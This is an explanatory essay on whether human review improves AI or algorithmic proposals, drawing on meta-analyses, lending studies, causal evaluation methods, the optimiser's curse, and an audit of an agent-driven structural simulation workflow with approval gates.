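The judges were choosing between two options, and the algorithm did this better than most of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how far such results depend on the task. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

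The results are in units of *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when the task was to decide | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
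| – when the task was to create | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – when the person was stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The first row shows that people do better with an AI than without one, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour such results, so the true gain may be smaller. This row doesn't show that people improve on the AI's own results. In the row for a stronger AI, people made the AI's results worse on average. Because the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, that row is close to a direct measure of what happens when people can correct a program that is better than they are.

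The figure for creating is encouraging for design, but it is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true average could be zero. The difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. Design work involves both creating, such as reshaping a rib, and deciding, such as accepting or rejecting a finished bracket. At an approval gate, engineers are mostly deciding.

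These averages are a poor guide to how any particular workflow will perform, because almost all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

Most of these experiments also used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's follow-up, finds much the same pattern in a larger collection. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Across 171, they fell short of the better of people alone or the AI alone by 0.35. The confidence interval for that loss overlaps with the earlier one, so the loss may not have grown, but better AI evidently hasn't removed it. Only those 171 effect sizes included the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether people improved the AI's output or made it worse.

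### Skill at the task and skill at spotting errors

We can explain why it matters who is stronger by splitting the reviewer's skill in two. Suppose a reviewer sets aside a share *s* of the program's faulty proposals and a share *a* of its good ones. Each time, the reviewer substitutes their own answer, which is good with probability *h*. The reviewer then fixes a share *d* = *sh* of the faulty proposals and spoils a share *f* = *a*(1 − *h*) of the good ones. If review is free and a spoiled proposal costs as much as a fixed one gains, the break-even condition becomes

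(*s*/*a*) × *h*/(1 − *h*) > *q*/(1 − *q*),

where *q* is still the share of the program's proposals that are good. The ratio *s*/*a* measures skill at spotting the program's errors, and *h* measures skill at the task itself. Someone who overrides at random has *s* = *a*, so their corrections pay only if *h* is greater than *q*, which means that they are better at the task than the program. A weaker person has to be selective.

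Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both cases. The researchers who ran it used the same setup, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time, for several tasks, including these two.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Assuming people's errors were independent of the AI's, those judging hotel reviews had to be at least 2.2 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, or they would do worse than the AI alone. Evidently they weren't. The people identifying birds would have improved on the AI even by overriding it at random, but not beyond their own accuracy of 81 percent. They reached 90 percent, so they must also have had some idea of when the AI was wrong.

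Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The bird example fits this, but a person can have one skill without the other. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposals are good. A senior engineer replaces 30 percent of the faulty proposals and 20 percent of the good ones with their own designs, which are good 80 percent of the time. A junior engineer's designs are good 70 percent of the time, but the junior replaces 50 percent of the faulty proposals and 10 percent of the good ones. The senior fixes 2.4 proposals and spoils 3.6, while the junior fixes 3.5 and spoils 2.7, so the junior is the more useful reviewer.

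The evidence that experts correct better is mostly evidence about *h*. In the plasma-etch game, for instance, senior engineers made progress more cheaply than junior ones, but they were working without an algorithm. High-performing truss teams, who were good at the task, did worse with an AI. Among the bail judges, experience made no detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of the type of participant either, although their experiments ranged from doctors to students and online workers. (This is weak evidence, because doctors and online workers did different tasks.)

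*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises a study by Riedl and Weidmann that separately measured how well people solved problems alone and how well they solved them with an AI. The two abilities were statistically distinct. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted performance with the AI but not performance alone. However, working well with an AI is a broader skill than spotting its mistakes, and may also include asking good questions.

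*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a rule for combining people and AI generally can't beat the better of the two if it considers only their overall accuracy. If an engineer is right 80 percent of the time and a program 90 percent, a manager who wants to do better than the program alone also needs to know in which cases the engineer is more likely than the program to be right.

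Direct evidence from scientists or engineers would be valuable here, but the well-known 2024 preprint "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" should carry no weight on either side. It reported data on AI-suggested materials and the judgement of the scientists who evaluated them. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and had asked for the paper's withdrawal.

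### Learning when the AI is wrong

People may be able to learn to spot errors, but most experiments give them little chance to do so. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026; first appeared December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only ten included feedback on the correct answers during the task. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

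With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference between the two conditions was larger when the AI also explained its answers.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave explanations | +0.30 (24 effect sizes) | −0.31 (148 effect sizes) |

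People can use an AI's explanations to learn when it makes mistakes only if they find out about the mistakes. Someone who reads 30 plausible explanations but never sees a result learns mainly that the AI can write plausible explanations.

This account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The 24 effect sizes come from four papers, and their interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational.

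All 370 effect sizes in the meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings. Professionals who do the same job every day have more opportunity to learn than study participants, but they don't necessarily get better feedback.

### Loan officers and bank advisers

In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators and an algorithm assessed real loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone.

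The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gain came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, as co-author Tian Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* in 2026. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators were most successful when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output, for example when the factors it highlighted did not fit the case. Showing them the algorithm's explanations did not make them disagree much more often, but they chose their disagreements better, wrongly rejecting fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

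Engineers could look for the same kind of inconsistency, and they don't need to be better designers than the program to see it. For example, if a program adds metal to an arm that its own stress plot shows as lightly loaded, either the shape or the plot is wrong.

Loan officers can also contribute by gathering information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. On loans made in 2024, the officers' changes raised profit on average, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 percent of the amount lent.

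Officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why a lawsuit had arisen. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, at the busiest hours, and around public holidays. They also added less when they asked for figures the AI had already processed, which Chen and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. The researchers had to calculate what the AI's version of each loan would have earned. They used only approved loans, so the average leaves out any good borrowers officers turned away.

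*Second Opinions* supports the same conclusion. The lending platform LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for a person to verify. Reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted.

People do not necessarily know more than an algorithm about the hardest cases. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that human underwriters matched an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky, complex ones. Algorithmic underwriting made 10.2 percent more profit overall. Underwriters in the experiment could not correct the algorithm, but the result suggests that complexity alone is a poor reason to involve a person. An engineer can contribute more to the design of a simple bracket, if the program doesn't account for whether a mechanic can reach it, than to that of a complicated bracket whose loads are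 all in the program already.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers at a German savings bank to recommend for or against investing in personal loans. Each banker judged ten loans, first alone and then with an AI's risk rating, and made the final recommendation. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI had used, so they had no information about the loans that it lacked.

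The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). This does not prove that their final say did no harm, because the data are also compatible with a loss of about 8 points. The bankers departed from the AI's recommendation in 30 percent of cases. Since each loan had only one right answer, a net loss of 3 points means that for every 100 recommendations they fixed 13 or 14 and spoiled 16 or 17, which is about as well as they would have done by choosing at random whenever they disagreed with the AI.

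The bank's customers nevertheless followed the advice more closely if they knew that a banker had worked on it. A further experiment suggested that this was because they felt more comfortable trusting a person, rather than because they expected better advice. These customers earned more by following the advice. But an engineer's signature might also reassure a client about a bracket, even if the engineer's review had made it no safer.

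## How to measure what a correction changed

A company that records every review knows how its corrected designs performed, but not how the original proposals would have. Suppose engineers corrected 100 bracket proposals last year, and 90 of the corrected brackets passed their tests. If 80 of the originals would have passed, the corrections led to ten more passes, but if 97 would have passed, they led to seven fewer.

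### Why counting overrides is not enough

Overrides are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure their quality. Two engineers might each review 100 proposals, ten of them faulty, and override ten. If one overrides only the faulty proposals and the other overrides at random, their counts are the same, but the second engineer replaces, on average, one faulty proposal and nine good ones.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not really reviewing its proposals. This comparison can identify someone who approves everything, but both engineers in the example would pass, since they override 10 percent of proposals and 10 percent are faulty. The comparison also requires a long record, because if 1 percent of proposals are faulty, a batch of 50 has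 a 60 percent chance of containing no faults. A high correction rate does not prove good oversight either, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

The cases a panel reviews have to include accepted proposals. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are faulty, and an engineer overrides ten, eight of them faulty. A panel that examines only the overrides will find that 80 percent were justified and may conclude that the engineer is catching faults well. But the engineer also accepted 12 faulty proposals. If the panel examined a random 30 of the 90 accepted proposals, it would find about four faulty ones and could estimate that the engineer had missed about 12 in total.

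Even then, the panel only learns which proposals were faulty, not whether the engineer's replacements were any better.

### Ways to find the missing result

The easiest method is to keep the original proposal and simulate both it and the corrected version with the same loads and settings. The simulated results can be somewhat wrong as long as the difference between them is accurate. If the simulator overestimates the strength of both versions by 10 kilonewtons, the errors cancel, but they don't if, for example, the mesh represents a sharp corner badly and only one version has that corner.

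Physical tests of both versions avoid the simulator's errors, but printed parts vary. Suppose copies of the same bracket differ in failure load with a standard deviation of 4 kilonewtons. If a correction raises the average failure load by 3 kilonewtons and the company tests one copy of each version, the corrected bracket will look weaker about 30 percent of the time, so the company needs to test several copies of each. The test loads also have to resemble those in service. The company should select the brackets for testing at random, because engineers who choose them may pick the corrections they are proudest of.

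A company can also block a random selection of corrections and use the program's version instead, as Zalando did with price overrides. The difference in results between allowed and blocked corrections is the corrections' average effect, including benefits that no simulator covers, such as easier servicing. This works only if blocking one correction doesn't affect the results of other products, and if expecting some corrections to be blocked doesn't change how people correct. Blocking corrections to a bracket is acceptable only if both versions are already known to be safe and the disagreement is about something like cost or printing time.

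Withholding some of the program's proposals, so that engineers handle those cases alone, measures the value of seeing a proposal rather than the value of being allowed to change it.

If a company assigns proposals to reviewers at random, it can also compare the reviewers' results, as researchers did with bail judges. This requires no blocking, but the comparison fails if senior engineers get the hardest brackets. The comparison also shows only which reviewers correct better, so the company still needs results from uncorrected proposals to find out whether even the best reviewer improves on the program.

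### Comparing the person, the program and both together

When an engineer strengthens a light bracket, nobody learns whether the light version would have held. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They use the *potential-outcomes* framework, in which each case has one result for every possible decision, but only one of those results occurs.

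In a hypothetical example, engineers either release a light bracket as designed or strengthen it. They can err by releasing a bracket that fails or by strengthening one that would have held. The company shows them the program's recommendation for a random half of the brackets, with these results.

| Per 1,000 brackets | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and held | 640 | 690 |
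| Released and failed | 60 | 70 |
| Strengthened | 300 | 240 |

Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same number of brackets that would hold if released. With the recommendation, engineers released 50 more of these, so they must have strengthened 50 fewer unnecessarily. We can work this out without knowing how many of the 300 or the 240 were unnecessary. The recommendation also led to ten more failures. If a needless strengthening costs ℓ times as much as a failure, the change in average loss per bracket is

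0.01 − 0.05ℓ.

Showing the recommendation is therefore worthwhile if ℓ is above 0.2, meaning that a failure costs less than five times as much as a needless strengthening.

The program never decides alone in this experiment, but the company can look up what it recommended in every case. When the program and the engineer agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When the engineer released a bracket that the program would have strengthened, the company knows whether it held. The company doesn't know whether the brackets that the engineer strengthened and the program would have released would have held without strengthening. If there are 40 of these per 1,000, the program would have made 40 fewer errors on them than the engineer if all would have held, and 40 more if all would have failed. The true difference lies between these limits, which get closer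 together the more often the two agree.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk-scoring system recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in a random half of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the system by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the error rate. The system alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable to the system if unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was then rearrested. Below that ratio, the range was too wide to tell which was better. These results are interim, and the court and algorithm differ from those in the study where most judges did worse than the algorithm.

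The method has an important limitation for design because it defines the right decision by what would have happened without intervention. Strengthening a bracket that would have failed therefore always counts as correct, even if the engineer put the metal in the wrong place and the bracket still failed. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would consider the results of both intervening and not intervening, which generally requires stronger assumptions.

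*Triage Score* (2026) estimates the average value of the decisions made by the person alone, the person with AI and the AI alone. It assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome. An engineer's private information breaks this assumption. If an engineer strengthens a bracket because of a vibration load that nobody recorded, the load affects both the decision and the bracket's chance of failing. The method is therefore least reliable for corrections based on private information, which are the best reason to keep a person involved.

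### When past proposals change later judgement

An engineer who has seen 200 of a program's proposals may judge the next one differently than a newcomer would. In the Wisconsin trial, the same judge decided cases with and without recommendations, so the recommendations the judge saw in some cases could have affected decisions in the others. An earlier analysis found no sign of this, but its test may have been too weak to detect it.

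*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how its effect changed with use or persisted afterwards. The paper proposes measuring four effects, illustrated here with invented figures for engineers in the sixth month of a trial.

| Engineer's history | Good decisions in month six |
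|---|---|
| Has never had the program | 70% |
| Has just received it for the first time | 76% |
| Has had it throughout | 73% |
| Had it until now and has just lost it | 66% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first receiving the program, here 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the change from having used it before, here a loss of 3 points. These add up to the *global effect* of 3 points, which is what a company that adopts the program permanently can expect by month six. The *skilling effect* compares engineers who have just lost the program with those who never had it. Here it is −4 points, which suggests that the skills of the engineers who lost the program have faded.

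Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating all four with what they call a stepped double wedge design. Some people always have the program and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times.

Showing and hiding proposals at random, case by case, is simpler but can misestimate the program's long-run benefit. Suppose regular use makes engineers agree with a program up to 20 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right, and the program is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions. If engineers who see only half of its proposals develop only half of that extra agreement, the trial leaves out the other 10 points. Each point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy (0.9 − 0.1), so the trial understates the long-run benefit by 8 points. If engineers instead tire of the program and start to ignore good advice,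 the trial will overstate the benefit.

In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when past exposure mattered a great deal, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. The design also assumes that the program stays the same throughout the trial. A firm with eight engineers and monthly software updates can't run such a trial. It could still compare each engineer's early and later reviews, but growing experience and software changes would affect that comparison too.

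### When the same simulator chose the proposal

Simulating a design before and after a correction can seriously bias the comparison against the correction. The program usually proposes a design because it scored best in the simulator. Each score reflects both the design's quality and the simulator's error, so the top design is likely to be one whose error was in its favour. Scoring the corrected design in the same simulator then compares it with an inflated score.

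Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose ten brackets would each really fail at 100 kilonewtons, and the simulator's errors average zero, vary independently between brackets, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 kilonewtons. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, according to a calculation by James Smith and Robert Winkler reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The winning bracket will therefore score about 107.7 kilonewtons on average, although it is no stronger than the rest. With three brackets the average overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations, and it grows as the program tries more designs. Running the simulation again doesn't help, because a solver given the same inputs makes the same error.

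Now suppose an engineer reworks the winner and really adds 3 kilonewtons. If the simulator's error for the new version has the same spread and a correlation of *ρ* with its error for the old one, then on average

apparent effect = true effect − (1 − *ρ*) × 1.54*σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors.

| Correlation between the errors | Apparent effect of a correction that adds 3 kN |
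|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 kN |
| 0.9 | +2.2 kN |
| 0.5 | −0.8 kN |
| 0 | −4.7 kN |

A small adjustment leaves most of the shape unchanged, so the simulator will probably make much the same error on both versions, and the comparison will be roughly fair. If an engineer substitutes a completely different bracket, the errors can differ enough to make a real improvement look like a substantial loss. A company that uses its simulator to judge corrections may therefore conclude that its engineers should make only small changes, even if their largest changes are the best.

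The ten equal brackets are an extreme case, but the problem remains when designs differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original paper, which had understated the curse for designs with different true values. For three designs whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published. Errors that the designs share reduce the curse. A wrong load that raises every score equally gives no design an advantage, though all the scores are still wrong.

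The program can choose well even when the score of its choice is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the overstatement of the chosen option from its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option. With ten equal brackets, the regret is zero whichever one the program chooses, but an inflated score is still a poor baseline for judging a correction.

The bias can also favour the correction. An engineer who tries five fixes and keeps the one with the best score has selected partly for luck, just as the program did. Accepting only corrections that raise the score causes a similar problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out an example that we can apply to brackets. Suppose a change weakens a bracket by 5 kilonewtons, and the simulator's estimate of the change has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 kilonewtons. The change will be accepted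 about 16 percent of the time, and when it is, it will appear to strengthen the bracket by 2.6 kilonewtons on average.

### What counts as an independent check

A second model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that training another model of the same kind on separate data may not be enough. In its example, performance rises steadily as a setting increases, then drops to zero at the end of the range. A straight line fits nearly all of the data well, but it keeps rising, so the optimiser chooses the highest setting, where the real performance is zero. A second straight line fitted to new data will be almost identical, so it will also predict the best performance at that setting.

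In bracket design, the setting might be how much metal the program removes from an arm, which collapses suddenly once it is thin enough to buckle. A surrogate model that is accurate on ordinary brackets can fail to predict the collapse, and so can a second surrogate trained the same way. The optimiser searches for extreme designs, so it may find the few for which the model is wrong.

Bastani and colleagues also tested the problem at a realistic scale by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities, set up so that no method could raise employment above the level of random assignment. A standard evaluation, which predicts outcomes with a model, still showed gains of around 60 percent. Of 55 papers in a leading management journal that reported gains from optimised decisions, 53 used evaluations with this weakness. Those gains may be real, but this kind of evaluation can't establish them.

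A company that wants to know whether a correction helped therefore needs an independent model or a physical test. If a fast surrogate chose the proposal, a full finite-element analysis of both versions gives a much more reliable comparison, provided that the loads are right. If the finite-element solver chose the proposal, the company needs to use a model with different assumptions or load some brackets until they break. In the example above, an independent model with no bias would score the original at 100 kilonewtons and the reworked version at 103 on average, regardless of the first simulator's predictions.

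*Fidelity Regret* (2026) measures how much quality a designer loses by using a simpler simulator to choose a design. It takes the best score that any design achieves in a more faithful reference model and subtracts the reference score of the chosen design. The paper applies this measure to genetic circuits, where one run of a more detailed model took as much computation as 67 runs of a simpler one. It also warns that part of the gap may arise because the two models measure different properties. For example, if the bracket that ranks best for stiffness ranks poorly for fatigue life, the stiffness model isn't necessarily wrong.

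### How many cases it takes

Even a fair comparison needs enough cases to separate a real effect from chance. Suppose a company randomly blocks half of its engineers' corrections and wants to detect a rise in the success rate from 70 percent without the correction to 75 percent with it. With the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect), the number of cases in each group is roughly

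*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

That makes 2,500 corrections in total, which a large retailer might collect in days and most engineering firms never will.

Simulating both versions of the same bracket considerably reduces the number needed. With two separate groups, much of the random variation arises because some brackets are harder to design than others. A paired comparison removes that variation, and only the brackets where one version passes and the other fails provide evidence. If corrections rescue 6 brackets in every 100 and spoil 1, the company needs about 220 pairs to detect the same 5-point gain. If they rescue 15 and spoil 10, it needs about 780, because the gain is harder to detect when more results change in both directions.

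Measuring strength, instead of recording only a pass or a fail, can further reduce the number of pairs needed. If corrections add 3 kilonewtons on average and their effects have a standard deviation of 6 kilonewtons, a little over 30 pairs are enough. A firm that makes ten corrections a year could collect those in just over three years, compared with 22 years for 220 pairs.

More pairs reduce random error but not bias. If the simulator understates the effect of every correction by 4 kilonewtons because it also chose the proposals, the average over 1,000 pairs will be precise but still about 4 kilonewtons too low. The company should run the pairs through an independent model and physically test both versions from a few randomly chosen pairs to check that the model gets the differences right.

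## Auditing a simulation workflow with human approval steps

Simulating a design before and after a correction can show whether the correction improved it. To find out how a faulty proposal reached the reviewer, and whether the reviewer had a fair chance of noticing the fault, a company also has to follow a design through the whole workflow and examine each point where someone could have stopped it.

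In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a workflow that makes a good test case. It generates a 3D shape from a few words, such as "a park bench". It then determines what supports the object and what loads it, assigns materials, calculates how it deforms and, on request, reshapes it to make it stiffer.

### Six gates, and who answers them

MechFoundry has six approval gates. For each gate, the last column of the table below gives an example of a mistake that would still let the solver finish and return a plausible result.

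| Gate | What the reviewer decides | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry input | The text, image or model that the shape comes from | Two arms of a bracket fuse into one |
| Physical scale | The object's real length | The bracket is 10 percent too long |
| Boundary regions | Where supports and loads act | A load acts on the wrong bolt hole |
| Boundary values | The size and direction of each load | A sideways load is missing |
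| Material | The stiffness of each part | A rubber bushing is as stiff as steel |
| Solver and optimiser settings | The fineness of the grid and the goal of the redesign | The grid is too coarse for a thin wall |

AI models draft many of the answers, and each takes effect only after the user accepts or edits it. The user can be a person on a web page or a coding agent on the command line. Luo and colleagues used Claude Code as the user in their tests, so no person answered any of the gates. A log may therefore show approval at all six gates for a design that no person has looked at.

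All six approval gates come before the solver runs. The agent inspects pictures of the solution and writes a verdict, but a firm that makes real parts would also need a gate for the finished design. That gate matters most after a redesign. MechFoundry's optimiser minimises strain energy, the energy stored in the deformed object, and penalises extra volume. GE's bracket contest also limited the maximum stress, which this objective leaves out. A redesigned bracket could therefore be stiffer but still deform permanently at a sharp corner.

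### The right answer to the wrong problem

Suppose a bar in a bracket runs between two bolts and carries a load at its middle. The real bolts let the ends of the bar rotate, but the reviewer approves a model that clamps them. Standard beam formulas give the clamped bar a quarter of the real bar's deflection and half its peak bending stress. If the real peak is 1,000 megapascals and the alloy yields at 900, the solver will report 500 and the bar will pass. A finer grid won't correct the error, because it only brings the result closer to 500.

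MechFoundry has some protection against such mistakes. Before generating anything, the agent writes a brief on how people use the object, what holds it and how large each load is. It marks every value as given by the user or decided by the agent. A script then estimates the deflection by treating the loaded part as a beam fixed at one end:

deflection = *FL*³ / (3*EI*),

where *F* is the force, *L* the length, *E* the stiffness of the material and *I* the cross-section's resistance to bending. If the solver's deflection is more than twice this estimate, the agent has to explain why. If it is more than five times the estimate, the agent must correct the case or report the mismatch.

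This check can catch a wrong unit at one of the gates, but not a wrong force in the brief, because the estimate and the solver both use that force. If the brief gives 200 newtons instead of 400, both deflections are about half what they should be and their ratio stays the same. The check also sets no lower limit on the ratio, because the estimate is meant to be an upper bound, so an object with supports that are too rigid will pass easily.

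The script does check forces that people apply against an outside reference. For example, it rejects a whole-hand grip force below 250 or above 500 newtons. For an engine bracket, the equivalent reference is the load specification, so an auditor should compare the approved loads with the specification rather than with the agent's brief.

Auditors also need to check whether the workflow's tolerances suit the part. MechFoundry accepts a shape if its size is within a factor of 1.5 of the real object's. That may be good enough for a teddy bear, but a plate modeled at 1.5 times its real thickness is about 3.4 times as stiff in bending as the real plate.

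### What the 50-object test measured

Luo and colleagues gave the agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, short descriptions of 50 objects, including a sofa, a leaf spring and a human femur. It completed all 50, taking an average of 6.5 minutes each. The agent's own model calls cost about $1.30 per object.

They then solved 47 of the cases again with conventional finite elements. The conventional meshing program rejected the other three because their surfaces intersected themselves. At the default setting, the median difference in displacement was between 4.6 and 6.6 percent, depending on the mesh. With a grid one level finer, it fell to about 3 percent. The rates at which displacement changes across the object, which determine the stress, differed by 16 to 19 percent at the default setting and about 8 percent on the finer grid.

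At the default setting, displacements in 14 of the 47 objects differed by more than 10 percent from those computed with at least one conventional mesh. Most of these objects had thin walls, narrow gaps or small supports, and a lightweight bracket is likely to have all three. The smallest cells are 1.5 percent as wide as the object's longest side, or 2.7 millimetres for a bracket 180 millimetres long, so a 3-millimetre wall would be about one cell thick.

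The comparison is good evidence about the solver, but it can't test the decisions at the earlier gates. Both calculations used the same shapes, supports and loads, so if the agent had clamped a bar that should rotate, both would have given the same wrong deflection.

To assess those decisions, Luo and colleagues had two panels of AI reviewers grade the geometry, the supports and loads, and the materials as high, moderate or low. One panel ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times, and the other ran GPT-6-Astra three times. Agreement between the panels was weak. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

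*κ* = (*p*o − *p*e) / (1 − *p*e),

where *p*o is the share of cases in which the graders agree and *p*e is the share expected by chance. If two panels agree on 55 percent of cases and would agree on 42 percent by chance, kappa is 0.22. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The panels reached 0.25 for geometry, 0.23 for supports and loads, and 0.19 for materials.

Reviewers running the same model usually gave the same grade, so a majority vote within a panel mostly repeated one opinion. Both panels gave a high grade to the geometry of 15 of the 50 objects, the supports and loads of 24, and the materials of 19. No human engineer graded the objects, so we don't know which panel was more accurate.

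The grades suggest that a human reviewer should first check the materials of objects with soft parts, such as foam cushions or rubber tyres. The researchers repeated the test with two cheaper models, and across all three models, both panels gave a low grade to the materials of 12 objects. Ten of those objects had soft parts.

The claw hammer shows what can happen when a questionable setup reaches the optimiser. Its strain energy fell by 62 percent, the largest drop among the 17 redesigns shown. But the GPT-6-Astra panel had given the hammer's supports and loads a low grade, though the other panel had not, and the optimiser had replaced the steel head and wooden handle with one averaged material. If the GPT-6-Astra panel was right, the optimiser stiffened the hammer for supports and loads that it won't have in real use.

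### What to record at each gate

An auditor working a year later needs to reconstruct what the reviewer saw, what they changed, and what would have happened without that change. The record below is an invented example for the boundary-values gate.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposal as shown | The picture and text on the screen: 9 kN straight down on the pin |
| Inputs | Load specification, issue C, and the shape file |
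| Versions | Language model, prompt, solver, code and random seed |
| Who decided | A named engineer, not the agent |
| Change | Added a sideways load of 2 kN |
| Reason | The specification lists this load, but the prompt left it out |
| Time spent | Seven minutes |
| Results | Peak stress and mass, with and without the change |

The workflow has to save the proposal as the reviewer saw it, since people can choose differently when they see the same design as a picture or as numbers. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) recommends that software capture versions, settings, code changes and random seeds automatically, and advises against managing feedback loops through undocumented intervention. An engineer who fixes a load by hand outside the workflow may improve the design, but the next run will start from the old load.

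Saving the prompt and the model's name may not be enough to reproduce a proposal. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help review hundreds of papers on the heat that cities release. The model ran on an outside company's servers and might word its answer differently each time, so the researchers archived every output and treated that archive as the definitive record.

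The last line of the record needs care when a correction changes the problem. Suppose the original bracket has a peak stress of 610 megapascals without the sideways load. The engineer adds the load, the program redesigns the bracket, and the new peak is 700. Under the full set of loads, the original bracket would reach 940, which is above the yield stress, so the redesign lowered the peak stress even though comparing 700 with 610 makes it look worse. If the specification confirms the corrected loads, both versions have to be simulated under them.

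A MechFoundry user can return to an earlier gate and change an answer, but doing so discards the steps that followed. The untouched proposal and its results should be saved first so they can still be compared with the corrected version.

The reason for a change is the hardest entry to get. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) studied design documents at a large software organisation. Documents that predated a new workflow earned only 41 percent of the available points for recording decisions and rejected alternatives. In the new workflow, an AI agent drafts each document, and the template requires at least one alternative and the reason for rejecting it. This fills the gap, but the agent can write a plausible reason for a choice that someone else made. Reviewers should therefore write their own reasons, and do so before they see the new simulation result, because it might influence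 what they write.

### Testing the review

To find the faults that nobody noticed, a second person has to check a random sample of accepted proposals.

Li and colleagues did something similar with papers that their language model had rejected. From 2,343 rejections, they sampled 90 high-confidence and 60 medium-confidence ones. None of the 90 papers was relevant, which puts the miss rate in that group below about 4 percent, though 4 percent of 2,000 papers would still be 80. Nine of the other 60 looked doubtful, but none proved relevant on a full reading. The researchers still checked the remaining medium-confidence rejections and found 12 papers that belonged in the review, none of which had been in the sample.

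A firm could group its accepted brackets in the same way and sample more from the groups where faults are more likely or more dangerous, such as brackets with thin walls or rubber mounts.

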